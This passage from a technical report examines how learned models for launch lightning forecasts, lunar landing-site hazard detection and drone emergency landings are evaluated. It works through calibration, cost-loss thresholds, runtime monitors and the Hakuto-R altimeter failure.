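LaunchCast predicts lightning up to an hour ahead in 15-minute steps, a timescale closer to that of a countdown. Its inputs include radar, satellite data and readings from *field mills*, which measure the electric field at the ground. McClung (2026), in *Lightning Prediction with Deep Learning at Varying Temporal and Spatial Scales*, reports that the model's area under the precision-recall curve falls from 0.47 to 0.26 over the hour. This score is roughly the share of warnings that prove correct, averaged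 as the warning threshold is lowered to catch more of the lightning. A model with no skill would score about the share of cases with lightning, so 0.26 may represent real skill if lightning is rare. Even so, at many of those thresholds, most warnings for the end of the hour would be false alarms.

NASA says that another system, Lightning-AI, detects 84% of lightning 15 to 30 minutes before it starts, but that detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate.

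LightningCast, which NOAA developed with the University of Wisconsin–Madison, predicts lightning from satellite images. CIMSS's *LightningCast and Cape Canaveral* reports that before a cancelled Artemis launch attempt, the model gave a probability of nearly 60% for lightning near Kennedy, and a satellite detected lightning within 40 minutes. An engine problem had already stopped the launch. The forecast was useful, but one success is weak evidence that the probability was accurate. NOAA planned to make the system operational in 2026.

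The squadron uses learned weather forecasts. Pultarova reports in *Google-inspired AI model improves Cape Canaveral space launch weather forecasts by 50%* that Atmo, a San Francisco company, began working with it in 2023. The 50% figure is the company's own claim of "up to 50%" better predictions for measures such as wind, temperature and humidity, and it does not cover lightning. In 2023, Saul and colleagues described the squadron's daily lightning forecast as manual, although *Update to the Lightning Probability Forecast Equations at Kennedy Space Center*, by Lambert and Roeder, had provided equations to support it. There appears to be no public evidence that a learned lightning forecast can clear a launch.

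### The cost-loss rule

When a decision does rest on a probability, the *cost-loss rule* gives the simplest threshold. Suppose that a delay costs C and prevents a loss L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Waiting costs C for certain, while going ahead costs pL on average, so it is cheaper to wait when

p > C/L

If a one-day delay costs $1 million and losing the rocket and its satellite would cost $200 million, the launch should wait when the chance of loss is above 0.5%. For a rocket and payload worth $50 million, with the same cost of delay, the threshold is 2%. If the forecast chance of loss is 1%, the first rocket should wait and the second should go.

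The rule holds only if waiting removes the risk, and tomorrow's weather may be dangerous too. If tomorrow's probability of loss is 0.3%, waiting is worthwhile only when today's is above 0.8%.

The probability used in the rule must also be the probability of loss. Suppose there is a 10% chance of lightning within 20 nautical miles, and such lightning would destroy the rocket one time in 50. The chance of loss is then 0.2%, below the 0.5% threshold. Someone who put the 10% straight into the rule would wait unnecessarily. The one-in-50 figure depends on the vehicle and its surroundings, so it cannot be obtained by improving the weather model.

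### Does 0.5% mean 0.5%?

The cost-loss rule works only if the forecasts are calibrated, at least near the threshold. To check this, evaluators group forecasts with similar probabilities and compare each group's average probability with how often the event happened. A plot of the results is called a *reliability diagram*. If a model gave a 30% chance of lightning on 200 independent occasions, lightning should have occurred on about 60 of them, and any count from 47 to 73 would be consistent with good calibration.

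A model can be perfectly calibrated and useless. If lightning occurs on 40% of days, a forecast of 40% every day is calibrated but never helps anyone choose between days. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), covers both qualities. For grouped forecasts it splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

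Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how common the event is. Lower scores are better.

The Brier score is a poor check on forecasts of very low probabilities. Suppose a model always forecasts 0.5% and the true rate is 1%. The calibration error adds only (0.01 − 0.005)², or 0.000025, to the score, while the uncertainty term adds 0.0099. The forecast is half the true risk, which is enough to reverse the launch decision, but the error barely changes the score. A reliability diagram with ten equal-width groups has a similar weakness because it tests forecasts of 0.5% and 9% together. McClung found high reliability up to four days ahead for BoltCast, a companion model that covers the continental United States, but this result does not establish calibration at 0.5%.

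Checking a probability this low takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, 600 independent cases without an event would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.5%. But if the rate were exactly 0.5%, 600 cases would pass without an event only about 5% of the time, so a well-calibrated model would usually fail this test. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, evaluators need about 19,000 independent cases, which would include about 95 events.

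At 109 launches a year, that would take about 175 years. Evaluators can check forecasts of natural lightning much faster, because they can do it every hour, whether or not a rocket is waiting. They would still have to find enough hours with forecasts near 0.5% and account for neighbouring hours sharing the same weather. Calibration on ordinary days may also fail in record-breaking weather, where older learned models did poorly. Evaluators can't check forecasts of triggered lightning every hour, because a rocket has to fly before anyone learns whether it triggers a strike.

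### When lives are at stake

Analysts can add deaths to the loss, but this may lower the threshold only slightly. Suppose the $200 million rocket carries four people and the analysts value each life at $10 million. The loss rises to $240 million and the threshold falls from 0.5% to about 0.42%. The rule would then allow a launch with a 0.4% chance of killing the crew in order to save $1 million. Many people who understand the arithmetic would still reject that trade.

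The cost-loss rule adds up costs and losses regardless of who bears them. A launch company saves money by avoiding a delay, while the crew and people on the ground bear much of the danger. The lightning criteria take this into account. They cover the rocket's planned path and the region it could reach after a malfunction while its flight safety system might still be vulnerable to lightning. That system protects the public from a rocket that has gone off course. Setting a maximum acceptable risk to people, separately from the cost of delay, would address this problem. Decision-makers could then use the cost-loss rule to choose among the options that remain.

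The rule also treats the forecast probability as known. If two equally credible models give 0.1% and 1.5%, their average is 0.8%, and under the rule the operator waits. The decision is the same when both models give 0.8%, although the operator might learn much more in the first case by investigating why the models disagree.

### The person who decides

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated output without checking it enough. It can lead a forecaster to miss a danger because the model gave no warning, or to act on a wrong warning despite evidence against it. People can also trust a model too little, as the Pittsburgh forecasters did when they dismissed Nadocast's tornado signal. By contrast, hurricane forecasters did well to trust Google DeepMind's forecast of Isaias's strength. These cases don't show how often people use such guidance well or badly.

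At Cape Canaveral, Senior Airman Jonathan Rodrigues identified a cloud risk before the launch of Crew-11 to the International Space Station, and the launch team delayed the flight by 24 hours. Jones credits him with protecting the crew, though the article was written to celebrate an award. The case shows why a forecaster must consider more than the probability of lightning, because a cloud can make a flight unsafe without producing natural lightning. It does not show that he improved on a learned model, and there seems to be no published comparison of launch forecasters working with and without one.

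This comparison would be fairly easy to run. Forecasters could record their own probability, look at the model's, and then record a final one. Scoring all three against the observed weather would show whether people improve on the model and whether they abandon good judgments after seeing it. *CISESS Observes Forecasters Testing Lightning Products* (Cribb, 2026) describes a suitable setting, a three-week trial in spring 2026 in which forecasters tried new satellite-based lightning probabilities.

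A low risk threshold produces many apparent false alarms. If a team delays every launch with a 0.5% chance of loss, about 199 of every 200 delays will turn out to have been unnecessary. Each delay may still have been the right decision, but the team will feel pressure to accept more risk, which is a practical reason to agree on the threshold beforehand.

Nobody on the launch weather team can waive a lightning criterion because the sky looks safe. If the team notices a lightning hazard that the criteria do not cover, it reports this to the official with final authority over the launch, who must not launch into the hazard. Operators could give learned forecasts the same limited role, allowing them to delay a launch but never to clear one. A forecast that wrongly predicted safe conditions could then not override the measurements, though false alarms would still cost money.

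## How is a learned choice of landing site checked against the terrain and the lander?

A lander in its final descent has to come down within minutes, and most robotic landers cannot climb back to orbit. Mission planners therefore choose a landing area before launch, using maps made from orbit. The lander picks the exact spot on the way down, when it is close enough to detect rocks. Learned models can help with both choices, but the two need different checks.

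### Choosing an area from orbital maps

*A New Robust Lunar Landing Selection Method Using the Bayesian Optimization* (2024) trains a model to rate the Moon's surface in cells 0.1 degrees across, or about 3 km at the equator. The model uses six properties of each cell, including slope, roughness and the number of rocks. It reaches 96% accuracy on cells held back for testing.

The team calculated the known answer for each cell in that test by scoring its six properties from 1 to 10 and averaging the scores, not from landings. The model then learned to predict that answer from the same six properties, so the 96% mainly measures how well it reproduces the team's scoring table. The team also split the cells at random, which puts close neighbours in both the training and test sets.

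The table needs validating too. A cell that scores 1 for slope and 10 for everything else averages 8.5, even though the slope alone could topple a lander. The training cells all lie between 15 degrees south and 45 degrees north, but the team applies the model to the whole Moon.

Geologists and engineers have months to examine a proposed landing area, so mistakes at this stage are relatively easy to catch. For the Mars rover Perseverance, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used its neural network SPOC to label types of terrain in orbital images of the eight candidate sites, which helped engineers judge how easily a rover could drive there.

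Orbital maps rarely show the rocks that could endanger a lander. The lunar slope map in the 2024 paper has points about 60 m apart at the equator, so a lander has to detect a 30 cm rock with its own sensors.

### From a scan to a landing site

Hazard avoidance typically takes place between 2 km and 500 m above the surface, according to Moghe and Zanetti's *A Deep learning approach to Hazard detection for Autonomous Lunar landing* (2020). A full system works in six steps.

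1. The lander scans the ground. A laser scanner, or *lidar*, measures distance by timing reflected pulses of light, and it works in the dark. A camera is lighter but needs sunlight.
2. Software turns the scan into a grid of heights, correcting for the lander's own motion. If the estimate of the lander's tilt is wrong by one degree, the slopes on the grid can be wrong by one degree too.
3. For each possible site, the software fits a flat plane to the ground. The angle of the plane is the slope, and the height of bumps and rocks above it is the roughness.
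4. The software places a model of the lander on the grid and finds where each foot would touch. It then calculates the lander's tilt and checks that no rock would hit the underside. Simpler systems skip this step and apply fixed limits to slope and roughness.
5. It marks each site as safe or hazardous and widens the hazardous areas to allow for error in the touchdown position. The result is a *hazard map*.
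6. It discards the sites that the lander cannot reach with its remaining fuel, then chooses among the rest.

Conventional software can do all of this with geometry if it has a grid of heights. Developers use networks partly to save time on a slow flight computer, and partly because a single camera image doesn't measure height directly. Moghe and Zanetti's network replaces the slope calculation and hazard marking. In *AI-assisted hazard detection for safe lunar landing*, Ostrogovich, Renga and colleagues combine a network with standard processing of camera images and lidar scans. In *A Hybrid AI-assisted Hazard Detection and Avoidance Pipeline for Autonomous Lunar Landing*, El Awag, Teodori and colleagues (2026) use two networks to estimate slope and roughness from camera images, and a third to plan the path to the chosen site.

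Moghe and Zanetti's network learns directly which ground is safe for a lander that tolerates a 5-degree slope, so engineers would have to retrain it for a lander that tolerates 10 degrees. El Awag and colleagues' networks instead estimate the terrain, and a later step decides whether it is safe for the lander. This second design is easier to check because engineers can compare a slope estimate with the real slope for any lander.

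### The same rock under two landers

Suppose a lander can stand at a tilt of up to 10 degrees. It comes down on an 8-degree slope with a 30 cm rock under its uphill leg. The rock adds

extra tilt = arctan(rock height / leg span)

For a lander with 4 m between opposite legs, the rock adds about 4.3 degrees, bringing the total to 12.3 degrees, which is unsafe. With a span of 9 m, roughly that of the Apollo lunar module, the rock adds about 1.9 degrees and the total is 9.9 degrees, just within the limit.

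It also matters which leg the rock is under, because the two tilts add fully only when they point the same way.

| Position of the rock | Total tilt, 4 m span | Total tilt, 9 m span |
|---|---|---|
| Under the uphill leg | 12.3° | 9.9° |
| Under a leg to one side | 9.1° | 8.2° |
| Under the downhill leg | 3.7° | 6.1° |

Whether a leg lands on the rock can depend on the lander's rotation. If the smaller lander has four evenly spaced legs, turning it by 45 degrees before touchdown would put the rock between two of them. Then only the 8-degree slope would tilt the lander, as long as the rock did not hit its underside. A map that gives one answer for each point must therefore be based on either the worst rotation or the direction the lander will face.

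The calculation treats the lander as a rigid object resting on two opposite feet. It assumes that the rock neither sinks nor rolls and that nothing touches the lander's underside. It also ignores speed, which can topple a lander even on safe ground. Suppose the centre of mass is 2 m above the feet and 1.5 m in from the edge the lander would tip over. On level ground in lunar gravity, a sideways speed of about 1.3 m/s carries enough energy to tip it over. On a 10-degree slope, about 0.9 m/s downhill is enough. A correct hazard map is therefore not much help if the lander's velocity estimate is wrong.

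The wider lander's margin of 0.1 degrees is also too small to rely on, because any realistic error in the measured slope could exceed it. Position error is often a bigger problem. If the 4 m lander can miss its target by up to 5 m, a foot could come down anywhere within 7 m of the target, and all of that ground has to be safe. If it can miss by 20 m, the area is about ten times as large. On rocky ground there may be no clear area of that size, however well the network detects rocks.

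The lander also has to reach the site. Suppose it is descending at a steady speed, so that its thrust balances the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s². To move sideways by a distance d in the remaining time t, it tilts its thrust one way for the first half of that time and the other way for the second half. This takes a sideways acceleration of a = 4d/t². The extra change in velocity that the engine has to supply, which determines the fuel cost, is

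extra velocity change = t × (√(1.62² + a²) − 1.62)

Moving 100 m takes about 0.8 metres per second of delta-v with 40 seconds left, but about 5.7, seven times as much, with 20 seconds left. Hovering for a better look uses another 1.62 metres per second each second. A lander that waits can detect smaller rocks but has fewer sites within reach, which is why Patel and colleagues model the choice under limited information. The formula leaves out the time the lander needs to turn and the limits on its thrust, both of which make late diversions even harder.

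### An early network and its two kinds of error

Moghe and Zanetti trained their network on elevation maps from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, adding noise and blur to imitate a lander's lidar. They used a formula to label the ground by its slope. They then tested the network on 100 maps from a different region, which is a stricter test than randomly splitting maps of one region into training and test sets.

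At first, the network made the two kinds of error about equally often. To reduce false safes, they changed the cost function to

cost = 1 − TS / (TS + K × FS + FH)

TS is the number of safe points that the network labels safe, FS is the number of false safes, and FH is the number of false alarms. The published version also has constants that help training. Raising K increases the penalty for each false safe.

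| Weight K | Hazardous points labelled safe | Safe points labelled hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 35 | 2.9% | 16.8% |
| 65 | 1.0% | 28.0% |
| 75 | 1.3% | 25.3% |

The trade is probably worthwhile at K = 65, even though the network rejects 28% of the safe ground, because a lander needs only one good site. But the 1% is the share of hazardous points that the network labels safe, and the risk at a chosen site depends on what share of the points labelled safe are hazardous. For the same network performance, that share is about 1.4% if half the ground is hazardous and 11% if nine-tenths of it is. Moghe and Zanetti kept only maps with 25% to 75% flat ground for training and prepared the test maps in a similar way, so their results don't cover terrain that is much rougher.

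The network also gave high scores to the hazardous points that it called safe. In the version without extra weight on false safes, these scores averaged 0.985 out of 1, so raising the cutoff for "safe" from 0.6 to 0.9 would have removed few of the errors. Most of them lay along the edges between safe and hazardous ground, so Moghe and Zanetti recommend landing well away from any edge. When they rejected every safe point that had a hazardous neighbour, false safes at K = 65 fell to 0.7%, but false alarms rose to 31.5%.

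A more basic limitation is that global maps from the orbiter's altimeter are far too coarse to show surface features of 20 cm, the largest the lander's specification allows. At 60 m between points, one of the network's 400-by-400 maps would be 24 km wide. The labelling procedure also filtered out small obstacles. The study therefore shows that a network can learn to recognise steep ground from a grid of heights, which a formula can already do, but not that a network can find rocks.

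Moghe and Zanetti argue that a network is still worth using because its training labels could come from a much more elaborate calculation, such as one that places every leg on the ground, without adding work during the descent. Their network took 67 milliseconds per map, within the five-second limit, but it ran on a desktop graphics card rather than a flight computer.

### Is a 50% chance of safety enough?

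The design El Awag and colleagues presented at a robotics workshop in June 2026 estimates how uncertain its slope and roughness maps are. It runs each network repeatedly with different parts switched off at random and measures how much the outputs vary. It then adjusts this spread by *conformal prediction*, which uses examples with known answers to find how wide the error margins must be to contain the true value as often as intended.

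The system combines the estimates into a probability that each site is safe, allowing for the lander's size. It discards sites below 50% and ranks the rest by a score based on safety, distance from the lander and clearance from hazards.

If the network's slope errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, a 50% cutoff for the probability that a site is safe accepts every site whose estimated slope is within the limit, however uncertain the estimate. With a 10-degree limit, a site estimated at 9.9 degrees passes whether the typical error is half a degree or five degrees. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, requiring 99% confidence would mean rejecting every site estimated above about 5.3 degrees. El Awag and colleagues also consider roughness, which makes their cutoff somewhat stricter, but a site at the cutoff still has an even chance of being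 unsafe.

The cutoff is only a first filter, and the ranking that follows also favours safer sites, but not always by enough. Suppose one site scores 0.55 for safety, 0.9 for closeness and 0.6 for clearance, while another scores 0.95, 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the first wins by 2.05 to 1.95, so the lander would fly to a site with a 45% chance of disaster even though it had enough fuel to reach the safer one.

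A cutoff on the probability that a site is safe makes sense when the lander has an alternative to landing, such as returning to orbit. A robotic lander without one has to land somewhere, so it should take the best site within reach, even if that site has only a 50% or 40% chance of being safe. For such a lander, it would be more defensible to treat fuel as a limit, discard the sites out of reach, and choose the safest of the rest than to apply a cutoff. Straight-line distance is also a poor measure of fuel, because the fuel needed for a diversion depends so much on the time left.

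The design has some sensible safeguards. The network that plans the path was trained on about 10,000 fuel-optimal landings, and a conventional method takes over if the starting conditions fall outside that training data. A separate controller follows the path, and in preliminary simulations it landed within a metre of the target. But those simulations used the lander's exact position, so they left out the navigation error that determines how much clear ground a lander needs. El Awag and colleagues show example maps of the networks' errors but don't report how often the networks mark hazardous ground as safe or safe ground as hazardous.

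The abstract of Ostrogovich and colleagues' paper also reports neither rate, only that their system found a secure site in every test. The number of tests matters because, by the rule of three, 30 successes in 30 tests would still be consistent with a failure rate of 10%.

### What synthetic terrain leaves out

Both newer systems learned from computer-generated scenes. Ostrogovich and colleagues started from real orbital elevation data, increased the resolution artificially, and could add rocks and craters. The hills are therefore realistic, but software generated the detail at the scale of a lander's legs, where rocks are dangerous. If real rocks are more often half-buried or closer together than the simulated ones, the test doesn't show how well the network would perform. As with any simulated data, the results have to be compared with real ones.

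El Awag and colleagues describe their error bounds as "distribution-free", meaning that the method doesn't assume the errors follow a bell curve or any other shape. It still assumes that the images it is applied to come from the same source as the images used to set the margins, so margins calibrated on rendered images may be too narrow for real ones.

Lighting is a particular problem near the lunar poles, where the Sun stays close to the horizon. With the Sun 45 degrees up, a 30 cm rock casts a 30 cm shadow. At 2 degrees, the shadow is 8.6 m long and can hide other rocks and small craters. Ostrogovich and colleagues accounted for this by varying the lighting in their simulations and including both temporary shadows and permanently dark areas. Lidar also helps because it supplies its own light. Neither cameras nor lidar can see through the dust that the engine blows up close to the ground,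 and by then it is too late to look for another site.

### What has flown

| Lander | How it avoided hazards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chang'e-3, Moon, 2013 | Used a camera during the descent, then a laser scan while hovering about 100 m up | Landed upright |
| Perseverance, Mars, 2021 | Matched camera images to an orbital map, then chose a site from a hazard map that engineers had prepared | Landed safely |
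| Blue Ghost, Moon, 2025 | Navigated by camera and steered around hazards twice | Landed upright |
| Athena, Moon, 2025 | Compared camera images with craters mapped from orbit | Tipped over |

According to published descriptions, Chang'e-3 and Perseverance used geometry and image matching during descent, not trained networks. The companies behind Blue Ghost and Athena have disclosed less about their software. There appears to be no public record of a lander using a trained network to choose its site during descent, so these flights support automatic hazard avoidance in general but provide little evidence about learned versions.

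The Athena lander's failure is relevant to learned landing-site selection. Athena came down 160 km from the lunar south pole, according to Qubit's *A NASA vezetője szerint Kína kizárhatta volna az USA-t a Hold legértékesebb* (2026). Its builder, Intuitive Machines, later blamed a noisy laser altimeter, the long polar shadows, and craters that looked different from those in the orbital images. The shadows and the unfamiliar-looking craters are forms of distribution shift, and they would cause at least as much trouble for a network trained on images that didn't match what the lander saw.

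China's Chang'e-7 was due to provide a polar test in November 2026. Scientific American's *China delays ambitious Chang’e 7 moon mission until 2027* (2026) reports that officials called off the launch on 23 August, a day before it was due, and that a typhoon was probably a factor. The mission will not fly until at least 2027. Blue Origin's Blue Moon Mark 1, which Qubit says is planned for launch in early 2027, could therefore reach the pole first. No spacecraft has yet soft-landed there.

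### Reviews in place of a certificate

An uncrewed NASA lander goes through mission reviews rather than certification by a regulator. Much of the evidence comes from simulations because engineers cannot fully rehearse a lunar landing on Earth. NASA-STD-7009, the agency's standard for models and simulations, sets out what a team should tell the people who rely on those results.

NASA wrote the standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers had used a conventional program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that struck the wing. The foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in the program's test data. Crater predicted serious damage to the shuttle's tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because they believed the program overestimated damage.

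Under the standard, a team first considers how serious the decision is and how much it depends on the simulation. The team then rates the simulation's credibility from 0 to 4 on several factors. The factors include whether the program works as designed, how well its results match reality, where its inputs came from, how sensitive the results are to those inputs, and how people have used it before. The team must report these ratings along with the uncertainty in its results, and warn decision-makers if it used the simulation outside the limits for which it had evidence.

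The rating for agreement with reality would probably be low for a network tested only on rendered terrain. The first version of the standard, from 2008, requires agreement with real-world data for the top rating on this factor. A team could improve its rating by flying the camera over rocky ground on Earth or by running the network on descent images from earlier landers.

The standard sets no general pass mark. A review board can see that the evidence is weak and approve the mission anyway, which may be reasonable for a cheap lander carrying instruments that their owners can accept losing. When NASA pays a company to deliver its instruments to the Moon, the company is responsible for the landing software. Crewed landers face stricter rules, and NASA does certify them as fit to carry people.

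### Emergency landings over a city

A drone that fails over a city has much the same problem as a lander, except that most of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021) study a drone that can no longer navigate and could come down on a busy road. They propose requirements that would let an operator count an automatic emergency landing as a safety measure in SORA, a risk assessment that European regulators use for drone flights. Their prototype uses a network to label what lies below and a runtime monitor to check the network's output. Their early results were qualitative.

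The same team's *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) compares an improved version with simply opening a parachute when something fails, and finds the learned system much safer. The parachute is a fair comparison because a failing drone will come down somewhere, but being safer than a parachute doesn't show that the system is safe enough to justify the flight.

Suppose a drone needs an emergency landing once in 10,000 flight hours, picks an occupied place one time in 100, and kills someone in a tenth of those cases. That is one death in 10 million hours. If it picked an occupied place half the time, as might happen with sites right at El Awag and colleagues' cutoff, the rate would be one death in 200,000 hours. Drones that together fly a million hours a year would then cause five deaths a year instead of one every ten years. A regulator can refuse to allow those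 flights, but a lander already on its way down can't call off its landing.

Hazards in a city also move. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 28 m in the 20 seconds that a drone might take to descend, so a site that was empty when the network chose it may be occupied by the time the drone arrives. Widening the danger zone around every person by 28 m would rule out most of a busy street. The drone can instead keep checking the site as it descends, but it then needs enough battery power to reach another site if the first becomes occupied.

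## What catches a wrong output in operation, and what if the check is wrong?

A *runtime monitor* checks a model's inputs or outputs while the vehicle is operating, and can reject an output or switch to a fallback. The safety net for collision avoidance uses a table of correct answers. No such table exists for camera images, so a camera's monitor has to rely on indirect evidence that something is wrong. That evidence can be misleading, and rejecting a correct output can be as dangerous as accepting a wrong one.

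### Is the input familiar?

One way to catch errors is to reject inputs unlike those in the model's training and test data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built monitors for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The simplest one checks that the aircraft is within the declared operating conditions, which are 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path that descends at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with limited roll, pitch and yaw. Engineers can verify rules like these much as they verify other software. But a rule can test only what someone has measured, and the images came without weather records, so this monitor could not check for fog.

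Another monitor measures a picture's brightness, its colour saturation, the amount of edges in it and how varied its pixels are. It rejects the picture if any of these falls among the most extreme values in the training images, such as the outermost 1%. That should catch a badly overexposed picture, but probably not a lorry on the runway, which hardly changes the average brightness.

The team also monitored the values in the network's last layer before the output. They recorded these values for runways that the network had found correctly in training, set limits around them, and rejected any later output whose values fell outside those limits.

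The monitors were tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, partly because of a strict standard that required the predicted and true boxes to share at least 70% of their combined area. The paper gives its results as shares of all images, which the table converts into shares of the wrong outputs and of the correct outputs.

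| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Picture statistics | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Catching 48% of the errors is of limited use when 39% of the correct outputs are lost too. A monitor that rejected pictures at random would reject wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, and the first two monitors do little better. Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, but three random monitors would combine in much the same way. They acknowledge that the system would reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use. However, the operating-conditions monitor is also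 meant to reject pictures for which nobody has shown that the network works, even if the network happens to handle them.

The team then degraded the test images. With the mildest random noise, the picture-statistics monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected practically every picture. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the same monitor caught only 16% of those errors. The internal-values monitor did worst under the heaviest noise, when the network was wrong on 82% of images and the monitor caught 6% of the errors. This monitor depends on the network's own processing, which the noise had disrupted.

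A monitor also needs validating if an algorithm sets its limits. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) sets numerical limits on light, rain, fog and speed for a self-parking car, then uses an algorithm to refine them on simulated drives. Two of the resulting rules apparently let the car continue in heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km, but not when visibility is better. This is presumably an accident of the simulated data. An engineer could spot it by reading the rules, but a similar mistake would be harder to spot in limits on a network's internal values.

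### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A network can assign high confidence to its outputs even when the inputs are unlike anything in its training data. Rejecting only low-confidence outputs can therefore miss errors on those inputs.

A classifier calculates a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes whose scores differ by d, the probability of the higher-scoring class is

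probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose a network distinguishes runways from taxiways using one measurement, x, and has learned d = 2x from examples with x between −1 and 1. At x = 1, it assigns a probability of 88% to "runway". At x = 5, far outside the training data, it assigns 99.995%. No training example supports the extra confidence, which comes only from extending the line d = 2x beyond the data.

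Large ReLU networks behave similarly. When an input moves far enough from the training data in any one direction, the network's units stop switching on and off. The network then follows a single linear formula, so the differences between class scores usually keep growing. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this almost always produces high confidence. They reduced the problem by training networks to give low confidence on images far from the data, with little effect on ordinary test accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score exceeds the others far from the training data.

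These remedies help with inputs that are mathematically far from the training data. A snow-covered taxiway may be missing from that data but still resemble its pictures of runways closely enough for the network to give a confident wrong answer.

A network that estimates positions can output a margin of error instead of a probability. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway and predict a standard deviation for each coordinate. On held-out images from the same dataset, the predicted standard deviation was typically about one pixel, which was nearly right but should have been about 20% larger. A monitor could reject any corner with a predicted standard deviation above, say, three pixels. This should catch the kinds of blurred images for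 which the network has learned to predict large standard deviations, but the team warns that unfamiliar images can still produce severe errors with small predicted standard deviations.

Developers also have to decide where to set the limit. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that lets the user choose the acceptable miss rate. It learns from 50 simulated flights in which a rudder manoeuvre ended in failure. In use, it predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead and compares that prediction with those failures. If the user accepts a 10% miss rate, the monitor raises an alarm whenever more than 10% of the recorded failures looked as harmless as the predicted state.

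This controls the miss rate for flights like the recorded ones, but with only 50 failures to compare, the method cannot support a rate much below 2%. It does not limit false alarms. A quarter of a second is too short for a pilot to react, so the pilot must watch the warning value as it rises, or the aircraft must respond by itself.

### Checking against physics or a second sensor

Valentin and colleagues added a check based on the known size and shape of the runway. The runway's four corners give eight coordinates in the image, and the camera's position and orientation make up six unknowns. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the detected corners, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and measures how far the detected corners are from those points. Satellite navigation receivers use a similar method to find faulty signals.

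The software divides each difference by its stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, after correcting for the fitting. If the stated uncertainties are right, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (eight minus six), and the chance that it exceeds a limit T is

false-alarm rate = e^(−T/2)

A limit of 13.8 gives one false alarm in 1,000 pictures. If the real errors are 20% larger than stated, the total grows by a factor of 1.44 and the false alarm rate rises to about one in 120. If the uncertainties are overstated, there are fewer false alarms, but the check lets more bad outputs through.

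In one picture, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No camera position fits both the correct corners and the wrong ones, so the total was large and the check rejected the output. The team then introduced the same error into all its validation pictures, and the results were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check catches this error, but the experiment did not cover the range of mistakes a network might make.

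The check misses errors that are consistent with one another. If the network shifts all four corners left by about the same amount, they almost perfectly match what a camera pointing slightly further right would see, so the total mismatch stays small even though the answer is wrong. An independent heading sensor could reveal the mistake, but a second camera beside the first might not, because the same glare could affect both.

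Engineers can apply a similar test to any quantity they can predict:

reject the measurement if |measurement − prediction| > k × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the difference when everything is working. If the measurement and the prediction have independent errors, σ² is the sum of their variances. The designer chooses k. With a smaller k, the check rejects more faulty readings but also more good ones.

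Suppose a lander's computer predicts that it is 9,000 m above the ground, with a standard deviation of 100 m, and the altimeter's standard deviation is 20 m. Then σ is about 102 m. With k = 5, the test rejects any reading more than 510 m from the prediction. A broken altimeter that reads zero fails the test. If the errors follow a bell curve, a working altimeter fails the test about once in 1.7 million readings.

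Now the lander crosses the rim of a crater whose floor is 3,000 m lower. The altimeter correctly reads 12,000 m, but the prediction is still about 9,000 m because it assumes level ground. The difference is 29 standard deviations, so the test rejects the correct reading and keeps the wrong prediction. The one-in-1.7-million figure held only while the prediction was right. The formula measures disagreement and cannot show which number is wrong. With a map of the crater, the computer could have added 3,000 m to its prediction, and the reading would have passed.

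### Hakuto-R Mission 1

A lander built by the Japanese company ispace failed in this way on 26 April 2023. The company describes the failure in *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023). The descent began about 100 km above the Moon. SpaceNews reports that the lander's computer calculated its altitude from an inertial unit, which tracks a vehicle's motion, and that the result at first agreed with the laser rangefinder. When the lander passed over the rim of Atlas Crater, the ground below dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude jumped. The software classified the rangefinder as faulty and ignored it from then on.

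When the calculated altitude reached zero, the lander was about 5 km up. It kept descending at about 1 metre per second, and at that speed it would have taken another 83 minutes to land. It ran out of fuel, fell, and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second. The company's account does not explain how a 3 km discrepancy became a 5 km one, though an inertial estimate drifts when no other sensor corrects it.

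None of this software used machine learning. Engineers included the filter to protect the lander against a failed sensor, and it worked as they intended. The American company Draper developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame and linked the failure to its own requirements for the software. A team could have verified the filter perfectly against those requirements and still lost the lander.

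The lesson applies to learned outputs because the filter did not depend on how the sensor produced its reading. If a network had estimated the altitude from camera images, the filter would still have rejected its correct estimates, and a more accurate network would not have helped. Similarly, a weather service that screened out any forecast far beyond the local record would discard a correct forecast of unprecedented heat.

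### Can a rejection be reversed?

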